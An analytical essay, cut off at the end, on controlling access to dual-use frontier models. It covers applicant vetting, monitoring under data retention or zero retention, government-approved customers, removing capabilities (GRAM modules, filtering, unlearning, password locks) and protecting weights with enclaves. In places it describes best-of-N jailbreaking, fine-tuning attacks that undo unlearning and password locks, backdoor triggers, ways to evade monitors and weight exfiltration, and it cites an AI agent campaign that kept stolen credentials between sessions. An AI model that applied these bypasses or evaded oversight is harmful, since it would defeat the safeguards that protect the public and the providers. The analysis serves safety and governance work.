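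These conditions are sensible, but the evidence for them applies only weakly to gates on dual-use models. Jarmak drew on 164 scholarly works, practitioner records, benchmarks and 17 cases from her own systems, and cautions that the strength of the evidence varies by topic. Her subject is software work, where a reviewer who doubts a change can run the tests again, whereas a reviewer deciding on access has no test that shows whether an applicant is honest.

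### Admitting applicants

OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak cover an applicant's identity, intentions, risk and likely value to wider security. Documents can establish identity fairly well. Reviewers must largely predict the rest from what the applicant chose to send. A published vulnerability or a client's reference shows that she has done honest work, but she may since have changed employers or lost control of her laptop.

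The reviewer can admit someone who will misuse the model or reject someone who would have used it well. The provider may never learn of either mistake, because it discovers misuse only if monitoring catches it, and a rejected researcher can go elsewhere. Applicants can learn from OpenAI's criteria what its reviewers consider, but not how often those reviewers are wrong.

To find out, a provider would have to test its reviewers. Jarmak explains why this is difficult with AI graders, and the same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose 2% of cases are bad. A random sample of 100 would contain about two bad cases, so a single miss would cut the measured detection rate from 100% to 50%. With 40 bad cases in the sample, one miss would change the rate by only 2.5 points. A provider could get 40 bad cases by adding invented applications to the queue.

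Adding another reviewer may help less than it appears to. In another of Jarmak's examples, two graders both pass 85 cases out of 100, both fail five, and disagree on ten. They agree 90% of the time. But each of them passes 90% of cases, so chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, comes to

(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

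Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, for example if they trust the same forged certificate. Reviewers who approve nearly everyone will also nearly always agree, whether or not their decisions are correct. This is a reason for caution about the top tier of Anthropic's programme, where the company and the US government review each new organisation together.

Applicants rejected by Anthropic can reapply, which corrects mistakes caused by too little detail in the application, but reapplying is not the same as appealing to someone who can overrule the first reviewer. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI, asks who sets the access tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are excluded from one. It also says that some security researchers do not understand what kind of access they have.

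### Judging flagged use

A reviewer of flagged use may have better evidence, because she may be able to read both the request and the answer. But often the system has not held the answer back, so the user already has it and she can only decide what happens to the account.

Most of what a reviewer reads will be harmless. The invented classifier described earlier raised 50,094 flags and caught 99 harmful requests. At five minutes a flag, reviewers would spend about 42 hours finding each harmful request. A provider therefore has to choose which flags people review.

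A single conversation may also contain too little information for a reviewer to judge it. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A reviewer who sees only one of these conversations will probably clear it. If she sees both, she may suspect an attack, although a penetration tester would ask the same things. To tell an attacker from a tester, she needs information from the admission stage about who the client is and what the client agreed to.

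### Granting exceptions

An exception removes a control, so granting one by mistake can do more damage than a mistaken ordinary approval. OpenAI, for example, says it may let some individuals into Daybreak Red, which is otherwise only for organisations. The reviewer of such a request has the applicant's reasons and few similar cases to compare them with. If she wrongly refuses, a defender may lack a tool during an attack.

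Jarmak's advice on giving coding agents more autonomy applies quite well here. She would widen an agent's authority one step at a time within a single class of action, and would not count a good record in one class as evidence for another. By that rule, years of careful malware analysis would not qualify a researcher for help with exploits.

Exceptions can also cover whole groups of customers. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors for 30 days, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. According to the company's *API and data retention*, the API enforces this rule by rejecting requests to Fable 5 from an organisation that has not met the retention requirement, unless Anthropic has authorised an exception. In an August risk report that Axios quotes, the company called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated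 attacks that span multiple requests".

On 1 September, about three weeks after that report, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until a new system was ready. Anthropic's software could still screen each of their requests, but it could not look for patterns across requests that were no longer stored. Anthropic had warned that retention would hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow, and on 19 August OpenAI had announced that it would keep offering zero retention. Whether or not competition was the reason, the staff who made the retention rule could suspend it.

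### Monitoring and confidentiality

Anthropic wants to keep data because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker tries hundreds of slightly different wordings of the same prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each had a 1% chance, the probability that at least one of 300 succeeds would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A system that kept no record of earlier requests could not connect the failed attempts. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

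Customers have good reasons to object. Strict rules govern who may read a law firm's privileged documents or a drug company's safety reports. A business that lets another company store its data may have to change contracts and notify its own customers. A stolen record of everything a security team asks an AI model would also be useful to an attacker.

Under the 30-day rule, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. It may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, even under zero-retention terms.

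Anthropic opened a public beta of its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards system on 23 November, according to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (2026). Customers can store their conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen credentials and signs of serious misuse, such as work on offensive cyber or biological capabilities. When they find something, they create a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team looks up the flagged transcripts, investigates and reports back to Anthropic. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to staff the alert queue.

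OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a different approach, called Private Safety Processing. Conversations stay on the customer's infrastructure or, in an option under development, on OpenAI's infrastructure under encryption keys that the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer. A customer who appeals can choose to share the relevant content, so a successful appeal may mean giving up some of the privacy that the system is meant to protect. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI's staff still review by hand because US law requires the company to report them.

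Review by the customer should work well against stolen credentials and AI agents that exceed their instructions, because the customer is the likely victim and knows what its staff were supposed to be doing. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because a front company would be investigating itself. OpenAI has some protection against this, since it receives a signal whether or not the customer cooperates. But an alert for severe cyber activity could look the same for a criminal gang and for an authorised penetration test. Anthropic seems to depend more on choosing trustworthy customers.

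Greater privacy also makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Neither company's announcement gives a rate of false or missed alerts, and Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the customers' data to train its classifiers. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that such a system is entirely feasible but that the difficulty is verification. In his view, zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

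### What encryption enforces and what the companies promise

If only the customer holds the key, OpenAI's staff cannot read the stored conversations, whatever their managers decide. But the automated monitor needs readable text to classify a conversation, so a computer must at some point hold it in that form. The provider also writes the monitor's software and could change it to pass on more than a category and a severity level.

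OpenAI's announcement does not explain what would prevent this. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical details were not public, and OpenAI promised a white paper for September. Judging from the announcement alone, encryption protects the stored conversations, but only OpenAI's promise keeps the signal narrow.

| | 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
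|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider's staff can learn from a flag | The conversation itself | What the customer reports back | Category and severity |
| What encryption can enforce | Eligible organisations can add their own keys | Nobody can read the stored data without the customer's key | Nobody can read the data on OpenAI's servers without the customer's key |
| What depends on the provider's word | Reviewers open conversations only for an approved reason, and deletion happens on time | The monitor keeps no copy and shows the text to nobody | The monitor passes on only the category and severity |

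Secure enclaves could turn more of this into technical enforcement. The general method has four steps:

1. The customer, or an auditor it trusts, examines the monitoring program and approves a particular version.
2. The provider runs the program in an enclave, whose hardware produces an attestation of exactly which version is running.
3. The customer's key service compares the attestation with the approved version and releases the key only if they match.
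4. The program reads the conversations inside the enclave and sends out only the permitted signal.

If the provider changed the program to copy out whole conversations, the attestation would no longer match and the key service would not release the key. Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, attestation and confidential computing (processing data inside enclaves) can give "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone. Tetali leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, but the August announcement does not say whether Private Safety Processing works this way.

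Tetali also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because every new version of the monitor has a new attestation, so an urgent fix for a jailbreak would have to wait until each customer approved it. Customers could agree to accept every version the provider signs, but they would then be trusting the provider again.

### Customers approved by the US government

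For Daybreak, the chain of people who could change an access decision ended inside OpenAI. In June 2026 the US government became part of that chain for some models. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, established a framework for the government to examine the national-security risks of the most advanced models for up to 30 days before their public release, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The order described participation as voluntary. RUSI adds that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, and that the government sees them before any other "trusted partner".

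Government reviewers can get the model and perhaps intelligence about who might misuse it, but they still have to predict how people will use it after release. RUSI notes that pre-release tests are not enough to establish what a model would add to a real operation, and that the companies acknowledge the limits of their own tests.

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 26 June it allowed selected US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol would go only to a "small group of trusted partners" that the administration had approved. ABC News reported that there were roughly 20 partners and that OpenAI had named none of them. OpenAI said the model did not cross its own risk threshold, but acknowledged that unforeseen risks were possible. It accepted the restriction as a temporary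 step, but did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

The GPT-5.6 Sol restriction was still administrative policy. The government approved the customers, and OpenAI had to use its own systems to keep everyone else out. Nothing in the reports suggests that the government held a key needed to run the model. OpenAI could in principle have refused a voluntary request, but it had just seen Anthropic withdraw two new models under a compulsory order. In discussing the executive order, RUSI likewise notes that the government can compel what companies now offer voluntarily.

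Companies that wanted early access had to find out how to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported confusion about the programme and suggested that membership might be among the most sought-after in corporate America. Applicants to Daybreak can at least read OpenAI's criteria before applying.

### Public authority and political selection

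There is a serious case for giving a government some authority over these decisions. The public would suffer from an attack on a power grid, while the company earns money from wider access. Intelligence agencies may know that an applicant is a front for a foreign state, which a business registration would not show. A government can also impose the same rules on competing companies at once. If every company had to retain data, Anthropic would not have had to worry about losing customers to a rival that did not. RUSI accepts that frontier AI warrants some attention from security agencies, and that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access, such as giving vetted experts versions of a model without guardrails.

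The objections are stronger against the US government's approach than against public authority in general. There is a plausible reason to keep a threshold secret, since a developer might train a model to stay just below a published one. That reason does not justify keeping the criteria for choosing customers secret or providing no way to challenge the choice. RUSI contrasts the executive order with the EU's AI Act, a published law that lets the EU's AI Office demand information and evaluate general-purpose models. Companies can read in the Act what the office may ask of them, though the Act does not guarantee good decisions.

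Opaque selection also makes political favouritism hard to rule out. Membership of a trusted group is commercially valuable, and Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had designated it a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. The dispute does not show that politics lay behind the June order, but some experts doubted the official reason. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5. According to ABC News, he told reporters that he had found no risks beyond those of other public models, including models made in China.

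RUSI also sees a danger in the lack of shared standards. Each company has to negotiate with the government alone, and one that the government has just labelled a security risk has little power to refuse. A common standard would help companies resist the pressure, though it would not end it.

Allied countries have even less influence over the selection. The executive order appeared on the day Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing abroad, and the Commerce Department soon showed that it could cut off foreign users overnight. RUSI expects such decisions to encourage governments to develop their own models. It points to a planned British "sovereign" model, whose backers include BAE Systems, and to the European Commission's new package on technological sovereignty. Such plans take more than a few weeks to prepare, so the events of June can at most have strengthened the case for them.

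Other countries may turn to open-weight models instead. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If more governments do the same, an American list of approved customers will affect fewer of the world's users. The rest will run models on their own computers, where no reviewer at the developer can reject an applicant or investigate flagged activity.

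## Whether a capability can be locked inside the model

Reviewers and classifiers can restrict access to a dangerous capability, but the capability stays in the model. With a good enough jailbreak, a user could get past Fable 5's classifiers and use the hacking abilities they guard, and an open-weight model may run without any classifier. A more ambitious approach is to give unapproved users a version of the model without the restricted capability, so that no prompt can extract it and classifiers don't have to recognise attempts to do so.

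### Separate models trained on filtered data

The benchmark for this approach is a separately trained model for each group of users. A developer could train one model on everything for a vetted biosecurity laboratory, and another on the same data without virology for the public. Wybitul thought this would resist attack well but was impractical, because a provider might need dozens of models. The number of possible models doubles with each subject that can be included or left out, from 16 with four subjects to 1,024 with ten. Each model needs its own training run, and a single run of a frontier model is very expensive.

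Filtering the training data seems to keep a subject out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, some with text on biology that could bear on weapons and some without it. Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a long list, about 8% of the total. The filtered models did much worse on questions about the missing subjects and no worse on unrelated ones.

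The team then simulated an attacker who has the weights by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material. This took 10,000 training steps and about 17 hours on two advanced chips. The models remained substantially resistant, whereas attackers can usually undo other safeguards within several hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that anyone able to run 100 could run more. They think good training text may be harder to get than computing power. The creators of the harmless stand-in material the team used reported spending over $200,000 on it and its test questions.

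A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they otherwise got wrong. An additional safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful subjects, helped against this, but no defence they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. They point out that a provider could use this weakness by hosting a filtered model and giving only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge. That would cost much less than training a second model, though a model that looks up papers may not perform as well as one that has learned the field.

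### How gradient-routed modules work

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, published in July 2026 by researchers at AE Studio, Anthropic and elsewhere, introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that aims to get the effect of many filtered models from one training run. Wybitul had proposed separate expert modules a year earlier but had not built them.

A language model learns by predicting the next token. After each batch of text, the training program calculates a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the prediction. Normally every weight changes, so knowledge of a subject, such as viruses, spreads through the whole network. Gradient routing changes only selected weights, depending on the subject of the text.

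GRAM adds small modules to every layer of the network that processes tokens individually, with one module per restricted subject. The large original part, which the researchers call the core, is always on. For an input *x*, the output of such a layer is

core(*x*) + *m*₁ · virology(*x*) + *m*₂ · cyber(*x*) + *m*₃ · nuclear(*x*) + *m*₄ · code(*x*)

where each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. In the main experiment each module was a tenth as wide as the core part of the layer. The update rule depends on the label of the batch:

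- On general text, the core runs and learns. In 20% of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.
- On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together. The virology module always learns from the result, but the core learns from it only half the time.
- Modules that a batch does not involve neither run nor learn.

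After 100 batches of virology text, the virology module has learned from all 100 and the core from about 50. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies this by describing the core as frozen throughout. The researchers let the core learn some virology on purpose because it improves the model's general ability. This weakens the isolation, and they can adjust the balance by changing how often the core learns from restricted text.

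After training, the developer removes a capability by setting its module's *m* to 0 or by deleting the module's weights. Software outside the model sets *m*, so a prompt cannot turn a module on. Values between 0 and 1 also work. Raising *m* gradually restored the model's ability in the module's subject, with no effect on general text.

### Isolation and general ability

The researchers measured success with a compute ratio, which compares how well a model predicts text on a subject with how well an ordinary model of the same size, trained on all the data, does. A ratio of 1 means the two predict equally well. A ratio of 0.5 means the model predicts only as well as the ordinary model did halfway through its training, and a ratio of 0 would mean complete removal.

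The first experiment used two million synthetic children's stories and a tiny model of 26 million parameters. Four of the 48 story topics, including alien encounters, got their own modules. The ratio for alien stories was 0.99 with the alien module on and 0.69 with every module off. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his home, the model wrote about a small alien when it had the module, and about tiny robots working in the fields when it didn't. In a separate test with up to 20 removable topics, the gap between kept and removed topics persisted.

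The more realistic experiment used models of 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of general data, made up of web text, code and scientific papers. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a specialised or private codebase. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total.

The researchers compared GRAM with three other methods. Filtering used a separate model for each configuration. The second method trained a single model on general text only, then added adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, for each restricted subject. The third, an unlearning method called MaxEnt, took a model that already knew a subject and trained it to be as uncertain as possible about that subject. The table averages results across five configurations, one with no restricted subject and four with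 one restricted subject each.

| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed subjects after an attack by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

GRAM removed subjects about as well as filtering did, using a fifth of the training compute and with a small loss on general text. But adapters did just as well overall and resisted fine-tuning slightly better. They also use a base model that has never trained on the restricted datasets, whereas GRAM's core was trained on about half the batches.

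The researchers found that GRAM lost less performance than adapters when all four modules were on, a combination the GRAM model had never trained in. Virology stayed at 0.95 with GRAM but fell from 0.95 to 0.78 with adapters. General text fell from 0.96 to 0.90 with GRAM and from 0.95 to 0.76 with adapters. The difference matters to a provider whose users need several restricted subjects at once.

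GRAM also coped better with missing labels. The researchers hid the labels on half the training data, which is closer to real web text. Filtering then let the unlabelled virology through as general text, and the ratio for removed subjects was 0.85, compared with 0.60 for GRAM. This is probably because, once a module has begun to specialise, unlabelled text on its subject mostly changes that module, even though every part of the network can learn from it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested an earlier form of gradient routing by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, and also found that routing did better than filtering when some labels were wrong.

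The last experiment repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. GRAM's ratio for removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, and filtering's fell from 0.67 to 0.42. Removal therefore improved with size relative to an ordinary model, but in absolute terms the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's virology score at 5 billion parameters was anomalous, which the researchers attribute to a change in their training procedure.

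Even the largest of these models is small by current standards. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applied gradient routing to models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it added adapters to already trained models and removed bad behaviour rather than dual-use knowledge. The GRAM researchers also do not know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

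### How fine-tuning reverses unlearning

Unlearning would be the easiest option if it worked, since a developer could apply it to an existing model. Before any attack, the unlearning method MaxEnt had the best removal score in the table. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from each removed subject. That is about half a million tokens, or 1.3% of what the ordinary model had seen on the subject. MaxEnt's score rose from 0.46 to 0.91, close to that of a model that had never unlearned anything, while GRAM's rose from 0.54 to 0.63.

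The speed of the recovery suggests that MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the knowledge, not erased it. O'Brien and colleagues found that the safeguard that disrupts internal processing also lost its effect quickly, even when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. An attacker could therefore undo such a safeguard without any dangerous text, and a company could undo it by accident while adapting the model to its own documents. MaxEnt is only one unlearning method, so a better one may hold up longer.

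GRAM's fine-tuning results look better at larger sizes partly because the attack always used the same half-million tokens, which was about 22% of the training text on each subject for the smallest model and 0.2% for the largest. At 50 million parameters the attack restored the removed subjects completely, and at 5 billion the ratio reached only 0.45. A serious attacker would collect more text for a larger model. The researchers say their test models a limited adversary, and they expect a better-equipped one to achieve partial recovery, even against filtering.

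### A password that the model has learned

Another idea is to keep the capability in the model but train the model to show it only when the prompt contains a password. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, although their purpose was to find out whether safety testers could uncover hidden abilities. They trained a strong model on answers from a strong model when the prompt included the password, and on answers from a much weaker model when it did not. The resulting model could program well but appeared incompetent to anyone without the password.

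Someone who could fine-tune the model could easily break the lock. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password.

*SudoLM* (2024) uses the same principle for access control. Authorised users put a key of ten random tokens before their questions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would give about 10^47 possible keys, too many to guess, which makes the scheme look like cryptography.

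A learned password resembles an encryption key only superficially. A computer cannot read an encrypted file without combining it with the key, and the security depends on a precise mathematical problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in a realistic time. A learned password is more like a line in a program that checks a code before running the next part. Someone who has the program can skip the check, because the next part is there in readable form. Nobody has proved that the model needs the password to give good answers. Another prompt may also produce them, and a small change to the weights often will.

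Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related limit. Kaneko studied backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, which attackers install by training it on labelled examples. The argument is short:

1. Suppose that training on a certain number of labelled examples teaches a model to recognise the trigger.
2. The training procedure is then an efficient way to learn the rule that defines the trigger.
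3. Anyone else with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn a close approximation of the rule.
4. So if a rule is too hard for others to learn from examples, the attacker could not have taught it to the model that way either.

Experiments on four language models were consistent with the proof. The attacker could install a simple secret rule and the defender could recover it, but both failed when the rule was as hard as a cryptographic problem.

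The proof applies only partly to access control. It assumes that the other side has the weights and many examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers. A thief may never have seen a valid password, but doesn't need one, because fine-tuning gets past it. Kaneko notes that other researchers have built cryptographic checks into a model by setting its weights directly. Even a perfect check would not by itself hide the capability behind it.

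Passwords have other weaknesses even when a model is hosted and outsiders cannot touch the weights. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) points out that users can share passwords, and it reports getting past password locks with adversarial prompts. In Locket, the provider instead identifies the customer by ordinary means and attaches adapters that make the model refuse whatever the customer has not paid for. In the paper's tests, the model refused every locked request under normal use, and attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time. Locket reverses GRAM's arrangement, because its base model has every capability and the adapters restrict it. Someone who stole the base model alone would therefore get all of them.

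### One model and three users

A GRAM model might have a core and two modules, one for virology and one for cybersecurity. A student with no special approval would use only the core. A vaccine researcher would also get the virology module, and a penetration tester would also get the cybersecurity module. For each request, the provider's software would look up the user's permissions and set the virology and cybersecurity switches to (0, 0) for the student, (1, 0) for the researcher or (0, 1) for the tester.

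| Adversary | What the adversary could obtain |
|---|---|
| The student, with a perfect jailbreak | Everything the core can do, but nothing from either module |
| The vaccine researcher, with bad intent | All of the virology capability, but not the cyber module |
| A thief of the penetration tester's credentials | The cyber capability, until the provider cuts off the account |
| An insider who can edit the permissions | Both modules |
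| A thief of the core alone | A permanent copy of the core, which the thief can retrain |
| A thief of the core and both modules | Everything, with no permissions to check |

The design is most useful against the student, because a jailbreak cannot reach a module that is absent from the model. The student could still paste virology papers into the prompt, as in the tests by O'Brien and colleagues. When Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, presented the work on the online forum LessWrong, someone asked whether removing knowledge would still help once models could work it out for themselves. Someone replied that it would, because a provider can watch for users feeding a hosted model large amounts of virology. This again requires monitoring requests, but detecting large amounts of virology is easier than judging a single question.

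With the vaccine researcher and the credential thief, the modules only limit the damage to one subject. Preventing misuse within that subject still depends on vetting and sign-in. The permissions are administrative policy, and the switches are technical enforcement only in the weak sense, because a thief who takes everything also gets the switches. Encrypting the modules separately could stop that thief from using them, but only if the thief did not also get the keys.

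A developer could put everyone in the position of the thief who has only the core by publishing the core and keeping the modules. Nobody, including the developer's own staff, could then restore the virology capability in a downloaded copy by changing a setting. They would have to add the missing module or train the core on virology again. According to AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called the research a promising way to improve the safety of open-weight models, for which refusals and classifiers offer little protection.

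But the core retains some knowledge of subjects whose modules are off. In the 800-million-parameter model with only the virology module on, the ratio was 0.76 for cybersecurity and 0.65 for nuclear physics, according to the project page for *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Only Lisp had nearly disappeared, at 0.07. If each subject's ratio does not depend on which other module is on, the averages imply a ratio of about 0.7 for virology when its module is off.

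### Whether dangerous ability can be separated

The main objection to locking a capability inside the model is that a dangerous ability may consist largely of general reasoning applied to a particular subject. Someone who understands how programs work, can follow a long chain of cause and effect, and notices when an assumption fails already has many of the skills needed to find security flaws. A developer cannot remove those skills without ruining the model for ordinary programming. Anthropic acknowledges that some dual-use capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

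The high ratio for cybersecurity, 0.76, may mostly reflect grammar and academic style, even though it seems to support the objection. The test measured how well a model predicts research papers, and much of any paper is ordinary scientific English, which a model can learn as well from general text as from a virology paper. When the GRAM researchers looked at sample sentences word by word, removing a module hurt predictions mainly for specialist terms, such as "fission" and "scission" in a sentence on nuclear physics. Some knowledge of the restricted subjects probably remains too. The researchers excluded Lisp from the general code but describe no similar cleaning of the web text, which presumably covers some virology and computer security.

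The tests also did not measure dangerous ability directly. A model that predicts security papers badly might still find a flaw in a program, but the tests did not include that task. Models this small could hardly have done it even with every module on.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering worked for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but other researchers had found that it did not reliably prevent toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. O'Brien's team suggests that filtering suits knowledge better than general tendencies. If so, virology is a fairly good candidate for a removable module, because knowing which mutations help a virus spread through the air depends on laboratory results. A model that has never seen those results cannot easily deduce them. However, the findings concern multiple-choice questions, and a capable model with a search tool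 could look up whatever is public.

Hacking is a much worse candidate for locking inside a module. The user supplies the program under attack, and developers want every customer's model to be able to read programs. A classifier can enforce Fable 5.1's ban on looking for flaws in compiled programs, but a module would have to separate that from finding flaws in source code, which looks like the same skill. Specialised exploit techniques might be separable, and removing them would at least slow a novice, but there is no evidence yet that this would stop a strong general model from working them out.

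This matters more as models' general ability grows. The gap that widens with size is measured between each stripped model and a full model of the same size, but an attacker cares about what the stripped model can do. If a future model's core could find serious flaws without its cyber module, deleting the module would not make the core safe to publish. A developer would have to test the core for dangerous abilities as thoroughly as the full model, including with fine-tuning and search tools.

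## Whether encryption and hardware can keep control of the weights

Removing a capability protects only the copies that lack it. The full model still exists, and its developer has to keep the weights from leaking because a usable copy cannot be recalled once it leaks.

Meta had this problem in 2023 with LLaMA, a language model it released in February for research. According to CyberScoop, the company gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. In March, someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan, and copies spread by torrent, which shares files directly between users' computers. In June, a U.S. Senate letter (2023) asked Meta how it had assessed the risk and how it was changing its practices now that anyone could get the model.

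Meta required approval for access, but each approved person received a full copy of the weights, so one careless or dishonest recipient would have been enough to cause a leak. Better vetting would have lowered the odds of that. Encrypting the file for delivery would have done little, since each researcher had to decrypt it to use it.

A similar leak would matter more today. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, expects software to stop shipping with security bugs within two to five years, because models as capable as Mythos will check the code before release. In the summary of a June keynote, Clinton (2026) warned that if the weights of such a model leak, "the advantage inverts overnight". That is probably too strong, since defenders would still have the model and could keep patching, but attackers would have it too, without classifiers or monitoring.

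### A protected deployment, step by step

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. To run the model, a computer has to decrypt them, and at that point whoever administers the computer can normally copy them. Confidential computing closes this gap by decrypting data only inside a secure enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), written by a security company together with the developer, describes how to do this for a large model. Each step depends on trusting somebody:

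1. **Encryption.** The developer encrypts the finished weights, stores the file with a cloud company, and puts the key in a key service, a system that uses keys only under set conditions. It has to trust everyone who could have copied the weights earlier, such as staff with access to the training computers.
2. **Building the loader.** Engineers write a small program that will decrypt the weights and run the model. The other parties have to trust whoever compiles it and whoever made the tools and software libraries it uses.
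3. **Attestation.** The cloud company starts the loader in an enclave. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs it. Everyone has to trust the chip maker to have designed the enclave well and kept its signing keys secret. They also have to trust whoever signs updates to the chip's internal software, because a bad update could break the isolation.
4. **Key release.** The key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with its list of approved versions. If they match, it sends the key in a form that only that enclave can read. Here the developer has to trust whoever can edit the list.
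5. **Decryption.** The enclave decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip. If that chip has no enclave of its own, the developer also has to trust the cloud company's staff and software.
6. **Limits on what leaves.** The enclave communicates through one narrow channel, which should carry answers and never weights. A bug or hidden feature in the loader could defeat this, so the developer has to trust the people who wrote and reviewed it.

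The parties can reduce some of this need for trust if the loader's source code is public and the build process is reproducible, because each party can then compile the program and check that the result is identical. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which the loader accepts only programs signed by the company's build server, which requires several engineers to have reviewed the code. This helps protect against a single rogue employee, but outsiders would still have to trust Anthropic's reviewers.

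Chip updates are harder for customers to check. According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD used an insecure method to verify signed updates, so an attacker could load a malicious update on a machine running AMD's enclaves.

The key service makes the design depend on administrative policy again. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could make a simple edit to gain permission to decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, but then has to build it securely. A third option is to put the service inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on securing model weights effectively requires this third option for its top two security levels, which are meant to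 withstand attackers up to the most capable states.

Someone also has to keep the list of approved versions up to date. If an old loader with a known flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start that version, receive the key through the normal approval check and then exploit the flaw.

Saltzer and Schroeder's question about who can change the access list, and who decides who may change it, therefore applies to keys too. Anyone who can edit the key service's rules can in effect decrypt the weights. If the developer's staff can edit those rules, the enclave may keep out the cloud company and outside hackers, but it does not restrict the developer.

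Limits on outgoing data are promising because weights are so much larger than answers. Suppose a model's weights take up a terabyte, and a server produces 1,000 tokens a second, or about 4 kilobytes of text. A thief who controlled that server's entire output would need about eight years to send out the weights. With 1,000 servers each sending a different part, it would take about three days, so the limit has to cover all the servers together. Anthropic says it may add such limits. It may also make the loader require a safety classifier's signature before running a request, which would stop an intruder elsewhere in the system from bypassing the classifier.

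### Splitting the key

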